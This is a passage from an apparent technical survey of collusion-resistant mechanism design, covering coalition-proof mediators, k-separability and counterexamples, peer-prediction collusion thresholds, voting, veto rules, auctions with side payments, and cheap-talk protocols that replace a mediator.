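A result on a related problem suggests that k-resilience may be the harder standard to compute. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies ordinary games, in which the players themselves act, and looks for the joint plan that leaves coalitions the least to gain. When a coalition's gain is measured as its members' average gain, a linear program finds the best plan in time polynomial in the number of joint actions. The method extends to the gain of the member who gains most, which corresponds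 to strong k-resilience. For the gain of the member who gains least, which corresponds to k-resilience, even finding a close approximation to the best plan is NP-hard, including in games with few joint actions. The paper does not study mediators who collect reports, so the result does not settle the present problem.

When two experts have the same information and do not collude, any lie produces contradictory messages, and to deter it the decision-maker must be able to punish both experts at once (*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, 2021). *Decision rules revealing commonly known events* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that an uninformed principal can learn anything that is common knowledge between two experts if each expert's bias is smaller than the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the possible actions. If the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, for example,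 each bias must be below 1/2. This is probably because a wide range of actions leaves room for one that both experts dislike.

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, does allow collusion. He proves that, under fairly general conditions, a colluding committee of informed experts will disclose everything if and only if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement for them over the outcome of full disclosure. The two-action results fit this pattern when all the senders can collude. Three dealers would all prefer that the customer always buy, so they disclose nothing. In Example A, any change from the receiver's ideal outcome hurts a technician, and full disclosure is possible. But the theorem concerns a committee that colludes as a whole, so it does not establish what a mediator with three or more actions can achieve against coalitions of between half and all of the senders.

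## When agents hold different private information

So far every sender has seen the true state. Arieli and colleagues extend their model to the case where each sender receives a private signal, such as the result of inspecting one part of a car, and payoffs depend on all the signals together. A signal profile, which lists every sender's signal, replaces the state. An outcome gives the probability of action 0 for each profile that can occur, and a truthful sender reports their own signal.

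The mediator loses its main safeguard when senders have different private signals. If all senders see the same state, conflicting reports prove that someone is lying, but honest senders with different signals can disagree. Collusion also becomes more useful, because senders can pool their signals as well as coordinate their reports.

### How a coalition changes what its members want

Arieli and colleagues illustrate the problem with five senders. Each receives a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and earns 1 if the receiver's action matches the majority of the signals. Suppose the signals are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The table shows what sender 1 should believe after pooling signals with different partners.

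| Coalition | Signals it knows | Chance that the majority signal is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 alone | 0 | 11/16 |
| Senders 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 7/8 |
| Senders 1 and 4 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| Senders 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Senders 1, 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 |

Sender 1 is certain that action 0 is right when colluding with senders 2 and 3, but prefers action 1 when colluding with senders 4 and 5, because at least one of the two unseen signals is then a 1 with probability 3/4. The order constraints and the mediator's recipe both depend on which action each sender prefers in a given state. Here that preference depends on who the sender is colluding with, which the mediator cannot see.

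This particular game is still easy if the receiver also wants to match the majority signal, because the mediator can follow the majority of the reports. Everyone then gets their preferred action in every profile, so no coalition can gain, whatever its size or information.

### k-separability and the extended theorems

Arieli and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the game is k-separable, meaning that in every signal profile, each sender's preferred action does not depend on which coalition of up to k senders they join.

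Under this assumption, there is again a list of order constraints, now between signal profiles that can occur (Theorem 3). A k-resilient truthful mechanism can implement an outcome if and only if the outcome satisfies the list and passes the receiver's test. The same holds for strong k-resilience, with its own list. Under the same assumption, the mediator can still quickly compute its response to any set of reports (Theorem 4).

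The proofs follow the earlier ones, with possible signal profiles in place of unanimous reports. For k-resilience, the four conditions for a constraint between two profiles apply only to the senders whose signals differ between them, since everyone else can report the same signal in both. In the earlier setting, truthful reports in any two states differed for all n senders, but two signal profiles may differ for only one sender, who can then make one profile look like the other by lying alone.

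The running time depends on how many profiles can occur. Twenty senders with independent two-valued signals have 1,048,576 possible profiles, which makes about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs to check. Every combination of their reports could be honest, so the mediator has no impossible reports to punish, and its rule consists only of the outcome it assigns to each possible profile.

### Who meets the condition

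Senders with fixed motives always meet this condition. If a dealer wants a sale whatever the car is like, nothing a partner tells the dealer will change that, and the same is true of a rival who never wants a sale.

Suppose five dealers inspect the same car and at most one misjudges it. The mediator recommends buying only if at least four call the car good. If the car is bad, at most one honest dealer will call it good, so two liars can raise the total only to three, and the rule is 2-resilient. Three liars succeed if one of the other two dealers has misjudged the car. If no dealer ever misjudged the car, the mediator could require five "good" reports and resist four colluders. Allowing for one honest mistake therefore reduces the largest coalition this kind of rule can resist from four to two.

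Technicians, who want the customer to choose correctly, usually fail the condition. Suppose two technicians have identical payoffs, but one has seen evidence for buying and the other has seen evidence against. Based on their own evidence, they prefer different actions. Once they pool their evidence, they have the same beliefs and payoffs, so they prefer the same action, and at least one of them has changed their mind. The game is therefore not 2-separable. This happens whenever two senders with the same payoffs can receive signals that point to different actions, which is the normal reason for consulting two experts.

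A lone technician among dealers and rivals can meet the condition if their signal is strong enough. Suppose good and bad cars are equally likely, the technician's signal is right 95% of the time, the others' signals are right 70% of the time, and errors are independent. The technician's signal gives odds of 19 to 1, and each contrary signal divides them by 7/3. Three contrary signals leave the odds at about 1.5 to 1, and a fourth makes the opposite conclusion more likely. If the technician loses equally from either mistake, the game is 4-separable but not 5-separable.

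### Two counterexamples to the extended theorem

Arieli and colleagues present Theorem 3 as a necessary and sufficient condition, but it is neither, even for k = 1, where every game is k-separable because an agent has no partners to learn from.

The test can reject outcomes that work. Suppose a car has two parts, each small or large with equal probability. The car runs only if the parts match. Each of two dealers knows the size of a different part, and the mediator recommends buying only if their reports match. Whatever either dealer reports, the other's part matches it half the time, so neither can change the chance of a sale by lying alone. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, and the customer gets the right action every time. But both dealers want a sale in every profile, so the order constraints require all four profiles to have the same chance of action 0, which would make the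 advice useless.

The constraints are too strict here because they apply as if each dealer could choose the profile in which to lie, which a dealer who doesn't know the other part's size can't do. But if the two dealers pool their signals, they can report a match every time, so the rule is not 2-resilient.

*Divide and Confer* (2025), which studies how to aggregate information from many senders, has a similar two-sender example. One sender's report picks the row and the other's picks the column in a table of acceptance probabilities. A single sender who knew both signals could pick both and secure acceptance. Two colluding dealers are in the same position, so a rule that relies on dividing information between them is safe only while the information stays divided. As the number of senders grows, each one's incentives should be modeled as those of an uninformed sender who can still shift the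 distribution of reports slightly.

The test also accepts some outcomes that fail. Suppose the five senders still want to match the majority signal, where signal 1 is favourable and action 1 is buying, but the customer is more cautious. The customer earns 1 for buying when at least four signals are favourable or for not buying when fewer are, and 0 otherwise. On average, a sender with an unfavourable signal prefers not buying, by 11/16 to 5/16, and a sender with a favourable signal prefers buying. The order constraints then require only that an additional favourable report never makes buying less likely, so they allow the customer's ideal outcome.

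But a sender with an unfavourable signal does better by lying. The lie matters only when exactly three of the other four signals are favourable, which happens a quarter of the time. In that case a majority of the five signals is favourable, so the sender wants a purchase. Lying therefore raises the sender's expected payoff by 1/4. k-separability limits what senders can learn from their partners, but senders can also learn from the fact that their report would change the result. Voters reason the same way when they consider how to vote if theirs is the deciding vote.

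In this game, the best rule under which no sender gains by lying alone recommends buying after four or five favourable reports, and 40% of the time after exactly three. A sender with an unfavourable signal who lies loses 0.4 when exactly two of the other signals are favourable and gains 0.6 when exactly three are. These cases have probabilities 6/16 and 4/16, so the expected gain from lying is zero. The customer chooses correctly 7/8 of the time, compared with 13/16 if they never buy.

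### A test that is safe whatever the colluders know

A designer can instead treat each profile as a state, use the preferences the senders would have if all the signals were public, and apply the strong standard to each profile separately. If no coalition member gains in any profile, none gains on average, whatever the coalition knows. This test does not require k-separability.

The same shortcut does not work for k-resilience, because members who do not know which profile has come up may each gain at different profiles, as senders 1 and 4 do in Example A when they agree to lie before seeing the state.

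The profile-by-profile test can be expensive. It rejects the rule for matching parts, and it gives the cautious customer nothing better than never buying.

Arieli and colleagues leave open whether the implementable outcomes can be found quickly without k-separability. For small games, a designer can write out the conditions for strong k-resilience. For each coalition, each set of signals it might hold, each joint lie and each member, that member must not gain on average. These conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities. Five senders with two-valued signals and k = 2 need 250 inequalities in 32 unknowns, which is easy for a computer, but both numbers grow exponentially with the number of senders. For k-resilience, each condition requires only that at least one member does not gain, so the designer faces the same either-or difficulty as with three actions.

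### Results on partly informed senders who collude

*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) studies voters who have private signals and can form coalitions. The goal is the informed majority decision, the one most voters would want if they had all the information. Majority voting can reach it if two camps want opposite things regardless of the facts, or if voters' preferences depend on the facts but are aligned. When two camps react to the same facts in opposite ways and are close in size, no mechanism can guarantee the informed majority decision in equilibrium. If the larger camp's share passes a certain threshold, however, there is a mechanism whose equilibria all reach that decision.

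Dealers and rivals are like the voters with fixed wishes, and technicians are like the voters whose wishes agree. As with the voters, the hard cases for a mediator are likely to be senders who disagree about what to do with the facts, such as a buyer's adviser and a competitor who wants only bad cars sold.

*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) considers observers who receive private signals about the value held by a source, some of whom collude with that source. A mechanism can make truthful reporting resist the collusion only if the remaining observers' signals are enough to identify the source's value, even if the mechanism knows exactly who is colluding. If they are enough, the mechanism can ignore the colluders and use everyone else's reports. A mediator who doesn't know which k people are colluding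 needs the remaining signals to be enough for every possible group of k.

### Sharing information and talking during the game

In the mediator's game, senders report once and hear nothing back, so colluders gain nothing by talking after they have pooled their signals and agreed on a lie. In other games, players may receive messages, act, or learn things at different times, so a definition of resilience has to specify how a coalition can use those messages, actions and new information.

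In 2008, Abraham and colleagues gave a definition for general games in which each player has private information, called a type. They evaluate a coalition's deviation using the types of all its members, and require that it fail for every combination of types. They also let the members talk through private channels while the game runs, and require that the coalition's payoff with these channels be no higher than its payoff from following the plan without them.

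They justify the channels with a four-player game. Players 1 and 2 each have a type of 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Every player can choose PASS or PUNISH, and players 3 and 4 can also name a number, 0 or 1. If anyone chooses PUNISH, everyone gets −1. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows.

- Players 3 and 4 each get 1 for PASS, 5 for naming player 1's type correctly and −5 for naming it wrongly.
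- Players 1 and 2 both get the same payoff as player 3 if player 2's type is 0, and the same as player 4 if it is 1.

If everyone passes, everyone gets 1. Without information, player 3 can only guess and gets 0 on average, so no coalition of three can gain. But if player 1 sends player 3 one message containing their type, player 3 names it and gets 5. Players 1 and 2 get 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3. (The paper gives 2.5, which does not match its stated payoffs.) Player 2 does nothing in this plan, so players 1 and 3 can carry it out alone.

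In a variant, players 1 and 2 still get the same payoff as player 3 if player 2's type is 0 and player 4 passes. If player 2's type is 1 and player 3 passes, they get the same payoff as player 4. In all other cases they get −5. Player 1 now wants player 3 to name a number only when player 2's type is 0. The table shows the average payoffs when player 4 passes.

| Plan | Players 1 and 2, original | Players 1 and 2, variant | Player 3, both games |
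|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3 guesses | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Player 1 tells player 3 their type | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Player 2 tells player 1 their type, and player 1 tells player 3 theirs only if player 2's is 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the variant, one round of conversation is enough for the players to do better than by all passing. Players 1 and 2 both write to player 3 at the same time, and player 3 promises to name player 1's type only when player 2's type is 0. All three then get 3 on average. Abraham and colleagues conclude instead that the players need two rounds.

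The second round makes the pact self-enforcing. If player 3 knows both types, breaking the promise raises player 3's payoff from 1 to 5 whenever player 2's type is 1. In the two-round plan, player 3 does not learn player 1's type when player 2's type is 1, and has no reason to guess it. Players 1 and 2 want the same thing, so neither gains by misleading the other. The number of rounds therefore matters when colluders cannot commit to a pact. Since k-resilience covers all pacts, self-enforcing or not, one round is enough to break the equilibrium.

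The example also depends on members not knowing each other's types at the start. The paper's first definition has no private channels, but it already evaluates deviations given the coalition's combined types. Taken literally, the equilibrium would fail this definition even if members exchanged no messages, because when both types are 0, player 3 can name 0, and players 1, 2 and 3 all get 5.

Later definitions explicitly let coalition members pool their information. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* describes a coalition's deviation in a game with a mediator by two functions, one that turns the members' combined types into a joint false report and one that turns their combined recommendations into joint disobedience. In *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (2026), where people report new private information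 in every period, a coalition's plan maps everything its members know, along with the public record so far, to their joint reports.

When a game lasts many periods, the designer must also decide what to assume a coalition knows about outsiders. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) supposes that everyone except one player may collude. When the coalition chooses its reports, it may know that player's past types but not the current one. This limit does not matter for the opening reports, because the mechanism's guarantee holds separately for every set of reports. The profile-by-profile test gives a mediator the same kind of protection.

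Allowing colluders to pool information can make the requirement hard to meet. Han, Tao and colleagues study a payment scheme in which each worker reports a high or low signal and earns more the better that report predicts other workers' reports. Suppose two workers have different signals and share them. They now have the same beliefs about everyone else, so they can both send whichever report pays more on average. The one who switches gains from being compared with the honest workers, and the other gains because the partner's report now matches. They prove that, if matching reports earn more than mismatched ones, this kind of collusion defeats truth-telling for any fixed group size of two or more once there are enough workers. Both workers gain, so the scheme fails even the weaker standard. The paper's own equilibrium concepts assume that colluders can agree on a plan but cannot share signals.

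## Evidence from paid reports, voting and auctions

Two workers can defeat the payment scheme by sharing their signals, but defeating it is much harder if they must agree on a lie before they see anything. Researchers have worked out how large a coalition truth-telling can withstand in several mechanisms outside the mediator's game, including this one. That size depends heavily on which of the four standards they use.

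### Paid reports

The payment scheme is a form of peer prediction, which an organiser can use when they cannot check workers' reports. Han, Tao and colleagues study a variant of a 2005 method by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. In their example, each of 100 workers sees a high signal with probability 2/3 and a low one otherwise. A worker who sees high thinks that any other worker saw high with probability 0.8, and a worker who sees low thinks that any other worker saw low with probability 0.6.

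The organiser therefore treats a "high" report as a forecast that another worker will report high with probability 0.8, and a "low" report as a forecast of 0.4. The organiser gives each forecast a quadratic score against every other worker's report, and the worker earns the average. The score is twice the forecast probability of the actual report, minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities.

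| | Other worker reports high | Other worker reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reports high | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Worker reports low | 0.28 | 0.68 |

This scoring rule is proper, so an honest forecast earns the most on average. If everyone else is honest, a worker who sees low expects 0.52 from reporting low and 0.20 from reporting high. An honest worker expects 0.627 on average over both signals. But two colluders who always report high each earn 0.92 when paired with each other, so a large enough group can gain by ignoring its signals.

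Han, Tao and colleagues apply the two kinds of equilibrium mentioned earlier to such groups. Both equilibria use the Pareto standard, the third rung of the ladder.

- Truth-telling is an *ex-ante Bayesian k-strong equilibrium* if no group of up to k workers has a joint plan that raises at least one member's expected payoff and lowers nobody's. Each member's expected payoff is an average over the signals that member might see.
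- Truth-telling is a *Bayesian k-strong equilibrium* if no such group has a joint plan that lowers no member's expected payoff after any signal and raises at least one member's after some signal.

In both cases the members agree on their plan before they see their signals and cannot talk afterwards. Han, Tao and colleagues give the example of a website that allows workers 30 seconds to report. Each report can then depend only on the worker's own signal, so a member who sees a low signal but keeps a promise to report high loses 0.32 in every comparison with an honest worker.

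Members who can share signals avoid this cost, so even pairs can then defeat truth-telling, as described earlier. In the example, reporting high is better against an honest worker if the chance that this worker saw high is above 0.6. If two members with different signals share them and both put this chance at 0.57, both should report low. The one who saw high gains about 0.057 by switching, and the partner gains 0.004.

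### How large the group has to be

Two numbers determine the threshold for a group that always reports high. L is what a member who saw low loses in each comparison with an honest worker, here 0.32. G is how much more a "high" report earns when the other report is also high, here 0.92 + 0.28 = 1.2. For a group that always reports low, L is 0.32 and G is 0.4.

In their Theorem 1, Han, Tao and colleagues prove that truth-telling is an ex-ante Bayesian k-strong equilibrium exactly when k is no larger than

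⌊(n − 1)·L/G⌋ + 1

for either kind of group. (If G is zero or negative, that kind of group is never a threat.) With 100 workers, the formula gives 27 for "always high" and 80 for "always low", so truth-telling survives groups of up to 27 and fails at 28. Han, Tao and colleagues say of the example that 27 colluders are enough to succeed, but by their own formula a group of 27 falls just short.

Theorem 2 gives the threshold for Bayesian k-strong equilibrium when n is large enough. The limit is now

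⌈(n − 1)·L/(r·G)⌉,

where r is the chance that another worker saw the same signal as a member whose signal the group ignores. For "always high", r is 0.6 and the limit is 44. For "always low", r is 0.8 and the limit is 99. Truth-telling therefore survives groups of up to 44. In a group of 45 that always reports high, members who see low exactly break even and members who see high gain.

The two thresholds differ because the pact hurts only members who see low. In a group of 40, each member expects about 0.68 from the pact in advance, compared with 0.627 from honesty. A member who has seen low expects only 0.484 from the pact, compared with 0.52 if everyone were honest, so the group counts as harmless under the second definition.

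A designer is safer using the lower threshold. In the group of 40, a member who sees low would get only 0.425 by breaking the pact and reporting low, because the other 39 still report high. Even a member who regrets the pact therefore does better by keeping it. The same is true in any group of 35 or more. Only groups of 28 to 33 need a way to enforce the pact.

The proof of Theorem 1 also shows that a group within the ex-ante limit cannot raise its members' total payoff. The limit of 27 therefore also holds under the total-gain standard, and payments between members do not help the group. Above the limit, every member of the group gains, so k-resilience fails there too. Strong k-resilience already fails at k = 2, because if one worker always reports high, an honest partner gains 0.0008 on average while the liar loses 0.107.

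The organiser can raise the limit by changing the scoring rule, as Han, Tao and colleagues suggest. The logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual report, raises it from 27 to 28. Paying 0.4 less in every comparison with a worker who reports high raises it more, to 40, because G becomes 0.8 for both kinds of group. A worker's own report does not affect this deduction, so honesty is still best for a lone worker. No proper scoring rule can do better in this example, because L/G for at least one kind of group is always at most 0.8 − 0.4, the difference that a worker's own signal makes to their forecast.

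### Voting when two camps want opposite things

Colluding workers want the same payments as everyone else, but a coalition in an election may want the opposite of what the majority wants. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies a vote on whether to accept or reject a policy that will have either a high or a low effect on inflation. The majority camp wants to accept the policy if the effect is high and reject it if the effect is low, and the minority camp wants the reverse. No voter knows the effect, but each has a private signal about it.

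The question is when majority voting has a stable plan that almost always gives the majority what it would choose if it knew the effect. A plan is stable here if it is an ex-ante Bayesian k-strong equilibrium. This is the Pareto standard again, except that it ignores gains below a small threshold that shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. The results are for large electorates, and the plan must not use any vote that is never better, and sometimes worse, than another choice.

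The answer depends on a, the majority's share of the voters, and on the coalition's share. Let p be the chance that a signal is right when the effect is high and q the chance that it is right when the effect is low, with q ≥ p, and let d = p + q − 1. The last column uses an example from the paper, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8.

| Majority's share | Limit on the coalition's share | Example |
|---|---|---|
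| above 1/2 + (1 − p)/(2q) | none | no limit above 68.75% |
| from there down to 1/(2q) | d/(2q) | 31.25% |
| next range | d·(a − 1/2)/(1 − q) | falls from 31.25% to 14% as a falls to 55.6% |
| next range | a curve | falls to 13.2% as a falls to 52.6% |
| down to 1/2 | d·a/2 | falls towards 12.5% |

The first row comes from *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, which considered coalitions of any size and found that no plan is stable below this share. Han and colleagues show that the majority can still get the outcome it prefers below that share if coalitions are not too large. The last range exists only for some signal accuracies, and when p = q the flat stretch and the curve both disappear. With perfect signals, there would be no limit on coalition size for any majority, because a minority cannot outvote a majority that knows which outcome it prefers.

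If the majority has 60% of the votes in the example, the formula gives a limit of 0.5 × 0.1/0.2, or 25% of the electorate. In the plan behind this figure, all minority voters vote to accept, whatever their signals. Majority voters reject after a low signal and accept slightly less than five times in six after a high one.

If the effect is low, the share voting to accept is 40% + 60% × 0.2 × 5/6, which is just under half, so the policy fails. If the effect is high, it is 40% + 60% × 0.7 × 5/6 = 75%, and the policy passes. The minority cannot add votes to accept, because all of them already vote that way. To defeat the policy when the effect is high, they must move a quarter of the electorate from accepting to rejecting.

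Majority voters have no reason to join such a coalition, because they already get their preferred result almost every time. That argument works for the Pareto standard but not for the two stricter ones. In the plan just described, the vote when the effect is low is so close that a few majority voters would tip it by switching to accepting, and a member of the minority might be willing to buy or steal their votes.

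When the majority is barely more than half, the best plan is instead for the minority to split evenly between the two options. The limit still does not fall to zero. In the example, a coalition needs about 12.5% of the electorate, or a quarter of the minority, to overturn the decision of a 51% majority.

### Veto rules

The plans above are equilibria, so they are stable only if the other voters follow them. A voting rule gives a stronger guarantee if, whatever the other voters report, no group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whether such rules exist depends on which deviations they must prevent.

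In a choice between options a and b, many rules, including majority voting, are safe if a group's lie counts only when every member gains. Almost none are safe under the Pareto standard. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao, 2024) restates a 2012 theorem by Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno. It covers three or more voters, each of whom may prefer a, prefer b or be indifferent. The only rules that can select either option and meet the Pareto standard for groups of every size are veto rules. Each veto rule fixes one option in advance, and that option wins whenever at least one voter prefers it. If everyone is indifferent, the rule may select either option.

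Indifferent voters cause the problem with other rules. Suppose that Ann prefers a, Cat prefers b and Ben does not care, and that b wins ties. Under majority voting b wins, but Ben can make a win by claiming to prefer it, which benefits Ann without hurting him. A dictatorship has the same weakness whenever the dictator is indifferent, although it is safe if groups collude only when every member gains.

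If one supporter is enough for a to win, Ben's report makes no difference, since a already wins because of Ann. Cat can get b only if Ann hides her preference, and Ann would lose by doing so. But this rule also lets one supporter of a overrule a hundred supporters of b. The theorem requires that voters can be indifferent. If every voter strictly prefers one option, the Pareto standard and k-resilience coincide, as they do in the mediator's game when every sender has a stake in every state, and majority voting is safe again.

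### Auctions with side payments

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, study auctions in which each bidder either wins or loses, has a private value for winning, and can pay other bidders to lie. An auction is *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to t bidders can raise its members' total payoff by bidding untruthfully, whatever the others bid. This is the total-gain standard with the added requirement that it hold for any bids by the others.

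They chose this standard because the Pareto standard allows collusion that costs almost nothing. Suppose that 100 people can share the $100 cost of producing a digital good. One values it at $0.99, 98 value it at $1 each and the last values it at $100. A well-known cost-sharing rule sells to the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share. If everyone is honest, only the last person buys, at $100, and nobody gains anything. If the first person bids $1, all 100 buy at $1, so the first person loses a cent and the last gains $99. The rule meets the Pareto standard because the first person loses, but if the last person pays the first two cents to bid $1, both gain.

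An auctioneer can exploit this weakness in the Pareto standard. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder can help the winner by bidding zero, without losing anything. Goldberg and Hartline modify the auction so that, with a small probability, it instead offers the item to a randomly chosen bidder at a random price. Losing bidders now give up some expected profit by bidding zero, so the auction meets the Pareto standard. But if two bidders have values of 10 and 9 and the random offer occurs 1% of the time, the second bidder gives up at most 0.045 on average by bidding zero, while the first gains about 8.9.

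For t of 2 or more, the t-truthful auctions are exactly the *posted-price* ones, which offer each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it price, possibly random, that does not depend on anyone's bid. An auction that resists collusion by pairs therefore resists coalitions of every size.

The proof divides a large lie into small ones. If Ann moves her bid slightly away from her true value, her expected loss is at most the size of the move multiplied by the change in her chance of winning. Bob's gain cannot be larger than her loss, or the pair would profit. A large move can be divided into m equal steps, and Bob's gain from the whole move is the sum of his gains from the steps. The same limit applies to each step, because the auction must also resist collusion when Ann's true value is where that step begins. The limits add up to 1/m times the full distance multiplied by the full change in Ann's chance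 of winning. This goes to zero as m grows, so Bob gains nothing from Ann's lie. The same argument in reverse shows that he loses nothing, so Ann's bid has no effect on him.

If all values lie between 1 and h and there are enough items for everyone, no posted-price auction can guarantee more than 1/ln h of the revenue from the best single price, or about 22% when h = 100. With a limited number of items, no posted-price auction can guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest possible total value.

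Suppose an auction of one item to 11 bidders always achieves at least a tenth of the greatest possible value. If only one bidder values the item, that bidder must win with probability at least 1/10. This probability cannot depend on the other bids. So when all 11 value the item equally, each must win with probability at least 1/10, and the auction must sell at least 1.1 items on average, which is impossible.

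### Allowing a small chance of failure

Goldberg and Hartline get better results by requiring only that, with high probability over the auction's random choices, no coalition of up to t bidders can raise its total payoff. Their auction for goods in unlimited supply works as follows.

1. Consider only prices that are powers of a fixed number, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on.
2. For each price, count the bids that are at least that high.
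3. Round each count down to a point on a grid such as ..., 100, 200, 400, ..., after shifting the grid by a random factor.
4. Charge everyone the price for which price times rounded count is largest.

A few colluders can change a count slightly, but the rounded count usually stays the same. If 1,000 bids are above a certain price, five colluders have about a 1.4% chance of being able to change the rounded count. With 100 bids, the chance is about 14%. The chance that t colluders can change the rounded count at any price that could matter is proportional to t/m, where m is roughly the number of winners at the highest of those prices. If both prices and counts are rounded to powers of 2, the auction earns at least a quarter of what the best single price would earn.

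A similar auction for a limited number of identical items achieves a constant fraction of the maximum total value, with a chance of failure proportional to t divided by the number of items. These guarantees limit how often a coalition can profit from a lie, but they don't limit how much it gains when it does.

Goldberg and Hartline's definition assumes that colluders can exchange money but not items. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, allow both, and show that a fixed price is then vulnerable to collusion if supply is limited and the seller picks winners at random from those who accept the price. Suppose one item is priced at 5, two colluders value it at 10 and 1, and an honest rival values it at 10. If the second colluder also accepts the price, the pair's chance of getting the item rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the second colluder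 can pass the item to the first after winning it. This mechanism is not a posted-price auction in Goldberg and Hartline's sense, because each bidder's chance of winning depends on how many others accept.

Kudva and colleagues propose using a machine-learning classifier to predict who is colluding. Their auction sets the price from the bids of the predicted non-colluders, sells to those bidders first and offers any remaining items to the predicted colluders at the same price. If the predictions are right, truth-telling is best for everyone, including the colluders as a group. Mislabeling an honest bidder as a colluder does more harm than missing a colluder.

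### How much a coalition can gain

When no useful rule is completely safe, a designer can also ask how profitable collusion would be. Huang and colleagues measure this for fair division with the two ratios introduced earlier. Their *group incentive ratio* matches k-resilience, and their *strong group incentive ratio* matches the Pareto standard. If either ratio is 1 for every coalition size, the corresponding standard holds in full. The table gives both ratios for coalitions of up to c people.

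| | Group incentive ratio | Strong group incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash Welfare | 2 | c + 1 |
| Probabilistic Serial | c + 1 | c + 1 |
| Round-Robin | c + 1 | no limit for c of 2 or more |

The results for Maximum Nash Welfare and Round-Robin appeared earlier. Probabilistic Serial is a rule for divisible goods in which everyone "eats" their favourite remaining good at the same speed until nothing is left. Huang and colleagues show that it gives the same result as Round-Robin when each good is first cut into a very large number of equal pieces.

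Dividing the goods limits how much a favour can be worth. In the earlier example, Ann values a painting at 100 and a vase at 1, and Ben likes them equally. Under Round-Robin, Ben could multiply Ann's payoff by 100 by taking the vase. Under Probabilistic Serial, if they both start with the painting, each gets half of both goods and Ann's payoff is 50.5. If Ben starts with the vase instead, Ann gets the whole painting, for a payoff of 100, slightly less than double. Ben loses nothing by doing this favour under either mechanism.

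## Replacing the mediator by conversation, or giving it more power

Every rule so far, from majority rule to posted prices, needs a trustworthy mediator to apply it. Rival companies that want to pool data, or computers in a network that nobody owns, may not have one. They can try to replace the mediator by talking to one another, and the size of the coalition this conversation can withstand depends mainly on the number of players.

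### What the conversation has to achieve

Abraham and colleagues (2008) compare three games. In the underlying game, players with private information each choose an action. In the mediator game, they first exchange messages with a mediator, and in the cheap-talk game, they first exchange messages with each other for as long as they like. A conversation implements a mediated equilibrium if, for any given private information, each combination of actions is as likely after the conversation as it is with the mediator. The conversation must also be an equilibrium that withstands coalitions of up to k players. Here n counts everyone who takes part, so in the car market it includes the customer.

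Some outcomes can be achieved without a mediator. In Example A, the senders can report directly to the receiver, who applies the repaired majority rule. Honest reports reveal the state, and the rule then gives the action the receiver wants anyway.

A mediator is useful when the outcome depends on withholding information from the receiver. Under the dealers' best outcome, x1 = 0 and x2 = 2/3, the customer buys a third of the bad cars. A customer who heard three reports of "bad" would not buy the car, and a dealer who ran the lottery alone would always announce "buy".

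*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* solves this kind of problem by adapting a 1988 protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson. For three dealers and a customer, with k = 1, the adapted protocol would work as follows.

1. Each dealer splits their report into four shares and gives one to each player. One share reveals nothing, but any two reveal the report.
2. Each player draws 0, 1 or 2 at random and shares the number in the same way.
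3. The players calculate with their shares, without putting them together, until each has a share of the recommendation. It is "buy" if most reports are "good" or if the random numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Otherwise it is "don't buy".
4. The dealers send their shares of the recommendation to the customer, who combines them and obeys.

The customer learns only the recommendation. The lottery is fair as long as at least one player draws honestly, because adding a random number to the others makes the total random.

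The shares are points on a random line whose height at zero is the hidden number. If one of four shares is false, the other three still lie on a line, so the players can identify the false one. With only three shares, they can tell that somebody lied but not who, since any two points lie on a line. For larger coalitions, the protocol needs 2k + 1 honest players to correct k false shares, so n must be greater than 3k.

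Abraham and colleagues also consider coalitions that include the receiver, and a sender and the receiver together can choose any action. So under the strong standard with k of 2 or more, their theorem applies to the car market only if every sender with a stake already gets their preferred action in every state. However, the protocol gives a coalition no options that it lacked with the mediator, so it should also preserve Arieli and colleagues' narrower guarantee, which covers deviations by coalitions of senders or by the receiver alone.

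### The thresholds

A *punishment strategy* lets the players outside a coalition of up to k members make every member worse off than in equilibrium, whatever the coalition does. The table gives the 2008 results for coalitions alone, all of which assume private channels between the players.

| Number of players | How well a conversation replaces the mediator | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k | Exactly, in a bounded number of rounds | Nothing |
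| 2k < n ≤ 3k | Exactly, in a finite average time but with no upper limit | A punishment strategy and known payoffs |
| 2k < n ≤ 3k | Approximately, in an average time that does not depend on the payoffs | A broadcast channel |
| k < n ≤ 2k | Approximately, in an average time that depends on the payoffs | Cryptography |

"Approximately" means that a coalition may still profit, but its members cannot all gain more than a small amount ε, which the designer can set as low as desired. In the last row, the conversation must also get longer as ε shrinks, unless a punishment strategy exists. "Cryptography" here means assuming that the players' computers cannot break certain standard codes.

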